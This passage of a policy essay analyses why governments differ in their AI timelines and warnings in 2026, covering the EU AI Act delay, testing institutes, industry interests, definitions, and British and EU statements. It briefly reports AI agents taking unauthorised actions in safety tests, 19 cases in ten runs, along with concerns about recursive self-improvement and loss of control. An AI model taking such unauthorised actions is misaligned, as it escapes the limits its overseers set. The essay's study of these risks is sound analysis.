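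The delay also makes little sense as a response to short timelines. A legislator who expected transformative AI at the start of 2030 would have had reason to avoid the delay, which cut the time the main high-risk rules would be in force before then from 41 months to 25. The law did not postpone the obligations on developers of general-purpose models, which matter most if AGI is close, and it gave the AI Office sole supervision of more of the systems built on those models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the changes for a broad pause in regulation.

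The AI Act's delay still harms job applicants, who must wait 16 months longer for protection. Some may wait much longer, because a company that releases a system before the new deadline can generally keep selling it under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies* (2025) reported that critics of the wider package feared the "biggest attack on digital rights". They may be right about the damage, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it on belief in early AGI. A government working out its own threshold should therefore not treat the delay as an example of preparation displacing other protections.

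Preparation could more plausibly displace other protections by competing for staff. The Commission estimated that its new tasks under the omnibus, mostly supervising AI systems, would require the equivalent of 53 full-time employees. Many people qualified for that work could also test frontier models, and until governments train or hire more of them, each one who moves to testing leaves a gap in supervision.

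## Why governments differ

Governments with the same forecast can spend very different amounts preparing for transformative AI, so their budgets don't show what they expect. Their public statements show only a little more, because ministers choose their words for an audience. Explaining why governments differ therefore means explaining both why some expect powerful AI sooner than others and why only some say so in public.

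At least eight causes could plausibly explain why governments differ. A government may have an institute that tests frontier models, a leading AI company at home, close contact with company leaders, or an industry to protect. It may define advanced AI differently or make its statements for a different purpose. It may also have its own national habits of foresight and regulation, or a new leader. Eight yes-or-no causes can combine in 256 ways, but fewer than a dozen governments have said enough to compare. These governments also influence one another, since France and Germany belong to the EU, and the British, Canadian and Australian institutes share methods. Comparing so few governments can't prove that any one cause is responsible, but it can show that some causes are not enough by themselves.

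### What officials believe and what they say

Outsiders rarely see what officials tell ministers in private, but on 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had the AI Security Institute publish its letter of advice. The institute's directors called recursive self-improvement highly uncertain, while Burnham told MPs that it had come a lot closer. His public words were somewhat stronger than the private advice but broadly consistent with it.

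The European Commission based its 2026 date on remarks by three American executives. Ursula von der Leyen said "we expect", but there is little sign that her staff had made their own estimate, so her statement was probably more confident than any belief behind it. In Canada, the public statement may have been less confident than the belief behind it. Evan Solomon said that the government took all the risks seriously, which a minister could say whether he feared a catastrophe by 2030 or thought the idea absurd.

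Many governments have said nothing about when AGI will arrive. Their officials may doubt it will come soon, may not have thought about it, or may have a date in mind and see no advantage in announcing it. Silence is therefore weak evidence of what a government expects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain government expects AGI by 2035, and that one in ten governments with that expectation would say so, while no other government would. If this government stays silent, that chance falls only to about 47%.

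### Inside knowledge

Testing institutes don't seem to explain why some governments offer earlier or more precise dates than others. Schwab and colleagues found bodies that evaluate AI in 11 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. Of these, only the European Commission is known to have given a near-term date for human-like reasoning, and it did so without the testing capacity that Britain has. The United Arab Emirates, which isn't among the 11, has set a deadline of spring 2028 for AI agents to run half of its federal government's work.

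Whether a country has an AI institute better explains what its ministers warn about. Britain and Australia have institutes that test frontier models, and ministers in both countries have said that proof of the gravest risks may come too late. But India and Singapore also have institutes, and their ministers have talked mainly about using AI.

The quality of a government's access to AI models may matter more than whether it has an institute. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in the first half of 2026. That could explain why Britain's warning was unusually detailed, but with only one such government, we can't separate the effect of access from everything else about Britain. AISI has existed since 2023, so its existence doesn't explain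 why a prime minister sounded the alarm in November 2026, though new findings might.

The effect of having a leading AI company at home is harder to test. Schwab and colleagues chose only jurisdictions where no locally based developer had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in a Californian law. They included Britain, presumably because they count Google DeepMind as American. None of the 20 jurisdictions has a frontier developer by their definition, so having one can't explain the differences among them.

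France and Canada come closest, with Mistral and Cohere, whose models fall below the line on estimated computing power. If having such companies shortened official timelines, the French and Canadian governments should expect AGI sooner than the Australian government does. French ministers speak urgently about AI, mostly to warn about dependence on foreign models, and the French government's experts did not expect AI to replace people in the coming years. Mistral seems to have influenced what the French government wants to build more than when it expects AGI.

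Contact with company leaders could explain the two best-known cases. Von der Leyen based the date she gave in 2025 on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang. The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham had formed his view of the danger through conversations "over recent days" with AISI and the heads of AI laboratories. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing and planned to speak to Altman soon afterwards.

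However, contact often has no such effect. The countries that signed the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit did not adopt Amodei's prediction of 2026 or 2027. When the EU's leaders met in Dublin, they heard from Arthur Mensch of Mistral and from Geoffrey Hinton, and did not announce a date. Whom a leader talks to probably matters, since Mensch has a European company to build and Amodei wants frontier AI development to slow down. Leaders' existing views can also affect whom they talk to, because a prime minister who is already worried about AI has more reason to call Amodei.

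### Industry, definitions and audiences

Some governments with AI companies to protect talk about winning a race and avoid talk of slowing down, as one would expect. South Korea fits this pattern very well, and France and Germany fit it fairly well. The Commission also fitted it in 2025, when von der Leyen called a European AI "crucial for our independence", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. A year later she supported slowing frontier AI development, although the EU was still trying to build its own AI industry.

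She may also have had an industrial reason for that, since a slowdown among American companies would give European ones time to catch up. But industrial interests explain speeding up and slowing down equally well, so they can't be used to predict which a government will choose.

The size of a country's AI industry might also affect how strictly its government regulates. Schwab and colleagues noticed that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted some of the most demanding rules for AI developers, while several countries with larger AI industries preferred voluntary ones. But none of the four bills had passed, and drafting a bill is much easier for a government than enforcing a law, so they left open whether having a smaller industry makes a government more ambitious about regulation.

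Much of the apparent disagreement over dates comes from different definitions. Japan's target of 2050 is for robots that learn and act by themselves, the Emirati deadline of 2028 is for software agents in government offices, and von der Leyen's date of 2026 was for something close to human reasoning. The three dates span 24 years but are compatible with one another.

Governments disagree about which existing models are the most powerful. Schwab and colleagues found 52 legal or official definitions of general-purpose AI, or of a type of it such as generative AI, in 17 jurisdictions. Only the EU and South Korea combined a definition with a numerical threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. South Korea sets the figure ten times higher and adds two more conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would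 therefore be in the EU's highest-risk class but not in South Korea's. Neither threshold defines AGI, but governments that classify today's models so differently are unlikely to agree on what counts as AGI.

Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement between governments. On 16 September, von der Leyen and South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, both discussed the most advanced models but reached opposite conclusions about slowing down.

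What leaders say about AI also depends on the purpose of the speech. On 27 August 2026 von der Leyen addressed France's largest employers' federation (von der Leyen (2026), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*). She called AI "an economic and technological battle" and one of Europe's most powerful ways to raise productivity, The National reports. She said European companies were adopting AI about as fast as American ones and now had to scale up. Twenty days later she told the European Parliament that it was time to slow down on self-improving models.

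The speaker was the same and the technology had hardly changed, so the audience probably explains much of the difference in tone. The two messages are also compatible, since a company can use more of today's AI while laboratories take longer to develop the next model. But between the two speeches, Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, so the speaker's beliefs may also have changed.

In Australia, similarly, Andrew Charlton warned about frontier models only eight days before Anthony Albanese gave a speech on how the country should use AI. The government is unlikely to have changed its mind about AI in that time. The two men were speaking about different subjects, and they may also have had different opinions.

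A speech's purpose is less useful for explaining why a speaker names a year for human-level AI. Von der Leyen named one in a budget speech. Lee Jae-myung and Lawrence Wong also discussed AI in budget speeches, in November 2025 and February 2026, but neither is known to have given a date for human-level AI.

### National habits and twenty sets of rules

Britain has a government office that writes scenarios, the EU has often passed detailed laws on technology, and Japanese ministries often rely on guidance. If these habits shaped official timelines, each government would discuss AI in its usual way regardless of the evidence. Schwab and colleagues, most of them at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, published the broadest comparison of these habits in an August 2026 working paper.

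Besides the 11 jurisdictions with evaluation bodies, they covered Brazil, Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that dealt with general-purpose AI. They classified individual provisions in four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- testing models and checking claims about them
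- banning certain uses or abilities, and detecting violations
- reporting serious incidents

When a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a result. Experts on each jurisdiction checked the findings.

The search found 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions. Of these provisions, 85 (22%) were legally binding, and more than half of the binding ones came from the EU and Brazil. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. Most governments had started to address the same risks, but few had imposed duties on the companies that build the models. Of the 11 evaluation bodies, only the European AI Office had the power to act on its findings.

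Some of these differences match national habits. Britain had 44 provisions, and the 12 binding ones came from two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing. None placed a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model, which fits the government's preference for testing models by agreement. Japan had no binding provisions, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

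South Korea fits this pattern less well, because it passed a binding AI law while Japan and Singapore relied on voluntary measures. Habits can help explain why Britain published scenarios and the EU passed an AI Act, but they change too slowly to explain why von der Leyen moved within 16 months from predicting rapid progress to supporting a slowdown.

The study can't show when any government expects AGI, because Schwab and colleagues did not collect expected dates. The strictness of a government's laws isn't a reliable guide either. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, a year before von der Leyen named 2026, and legislators could have supported its rules on dangerous models without thinking such models were close.

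Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on loss of control, which they defined to include AI that recursively improves itself. They found 11 such provisions among the rules on risk assessment. Five of these required an assessment before a model's release, and all five came from the EU. The EU had taken the danger seriously enough to write it into its rules, but this doesn't show that it expected the danger sooner than Britain did. Britain gave one of the strongest warnings in 2026 without requiring such assessments from developers.

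The study has other limits. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions for variety, so their percentages don't describe the world as a whole. They left out documents on defence and national security, where a government that feared that transformative AI would arrive early might well put its plans. They recorded what the documents require, not what officials do. Their search ended in July, before von der Leyen and Burnham gave their warnings.

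### A new prime minister and the same president

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, so his warning could reflect a change of leader. In an analysis of the handover published that week by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Cavanaugh and Singer emphasised what he had inherited, including AISI, which Conservative and Labour governments had built up over three years. They thought the challenge on AI would be to balance domestic priorities with a more difficult geopolitical environment. At home, some data centres faced a 15-year wait for a grid connection, according to the government, and industrial electricity cost three times as much as in the United States.

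Cavanaugh and Singer did not discuss when AGI might arrive, so their analysis can't show whether Burnham brought a different timeline into office. The government's language stayed consistent, though. In Burnham's first week, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that countries had "a narrow window to decide whether they shape AI or get shaped by it". He was describing a deadline for competing with other countries, and officials in France or South Korea could have said the same.

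Burnham's warning about self-improvement came four months later. If he had taken office expecting transformative AI unusually soon, he might have given it sooner, although new prime ministers have many other priorities. It seems more likely that he drew attention to concerns AISI already had. A different prime minister might have kept the same letter private.

Elsewhere, policies changed without a new leader or stayed much the same despite one. Von der Leyen was president of the Commission throughout, yet her public position changed more than Britain's. South Korea's science ministry proposed funding the core technology for AGI before Lee became president in June 2025, and it kept pursuing ambitious models under him.

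### London and Brussels in autumn 2026

By the end of November, Burnham and von der Leyen had both warned about AI that improves itself. The sequence of events helps show whether their positions had really converged, and why.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | AISI and two developers describe unauthorised actions by AI agents during tests |
| 27 August | Von der Leyen calls AI an economic battle |
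| 12 September | Amodei calls for companies to "pace the frontier" |
| 16 September | Von der Leyen supports a slowdown; Bae rejects one for South Korea |
| 12 October | AISI staff write that risks are emerging during development |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed |
| 13 November | EU leaders in Dublin call for faster adoption of AI |
| 28 November | Burnham speaks to Amodei and Hassabis |
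| 29 November | AISI's directors write to Burnham |
| 30 November | Burnham warns of a tipping point; the Commission's envoy gives Europe 12 to 18 months to act |

The British government and the European Commission came to describe the danger in more similar terms, and both wanted countries to work together on testing models. But they did not converge on a timeline. In 2025 the Commission's president had named a year and Britain's government had not. By late 2026 both leaders were giving warnings without dates, so their statements became more alike partly because the Commission president's became less specific.

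They also proposed different remedies. Von der Leyen wanted talks with the laboratories about pacing frontier AI development, while Burnham wanted an agreement between countries on human control and did not say that companies should slow down. The Commission sent mixed messages, since its envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, was urging Europe to hurry on the day that Burnham spoke. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen praised guardrails even though the Commission had worked with the technology industry to deregulate.

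Shared evidence explains some of the autumn's warnings. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action in ten test runs. Von der Leyen cited similar incidents in her address. But the July accounts were already public when she spoke to French employers in August, so they don't explain why she called for a slowdown three weeks later. METR's estimate can't explain it either, because it came out seven weeks after her address.

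Amodei's essay explains the timing much better. It appeared four days before the annual address, in which she used the essay's central phrase and cited the opinion of company leaders. The address gave her an occasion to respond, but its date alone doesn't explain what she chose to say.

The British case is harder because the evidence came largely from the companies giving the warnings. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about AISI's letter, lists METR's estimate and several company figures among its evidence. OpenAI said each of its researchers directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day they worked, up from half a day at the start of the year. It had also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its models to get that rating. METR's estimate also depended on Anthropic's data. The Straits Times reports that AISI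 added its own judgement that existing safety methods have "significant limitations". AISI's letter was therefore more than a company warning, but it wasn't independent of the companies.

Politics probably influenced when and how Burnham spoke. MPs were about to question him, a parliamentary committee had just called for new laws, and hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. Britain was also about to take over the G20 presidency, and Burnham needed a theme for it. These pressures help explain why the warning came on 30 November and led to a proposal for a compact. They explain the warning's content less well, since a cyberattack and a summit could have produced a speech about hackers alone.

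If the new evidence had been enough by itself, other leaders should have reacted to it too. The EU's heads of government met eight days after METR published its estimate, but publicly emphasised investment and adoption. They may not have known about METR's findings, or may have doubted them because Anthropic had redacted so much. Or they may have been alarmed in private but found money easier to discuss.

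On balance, company warnings best explain why von der Leyen called for a slowdown in September. In Britain, new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research best explains what Burnham said, and politics best explains why he said it that day. The conclusion about Britain is less certain, and it would help to know when Burnham first asked AISI for advice on self-improvement. If he asked before 5 November, METR's published estimate did not prompt the request. If he asked after speaking to Amodei and Hassabis, that would suggest the companies prompted it.
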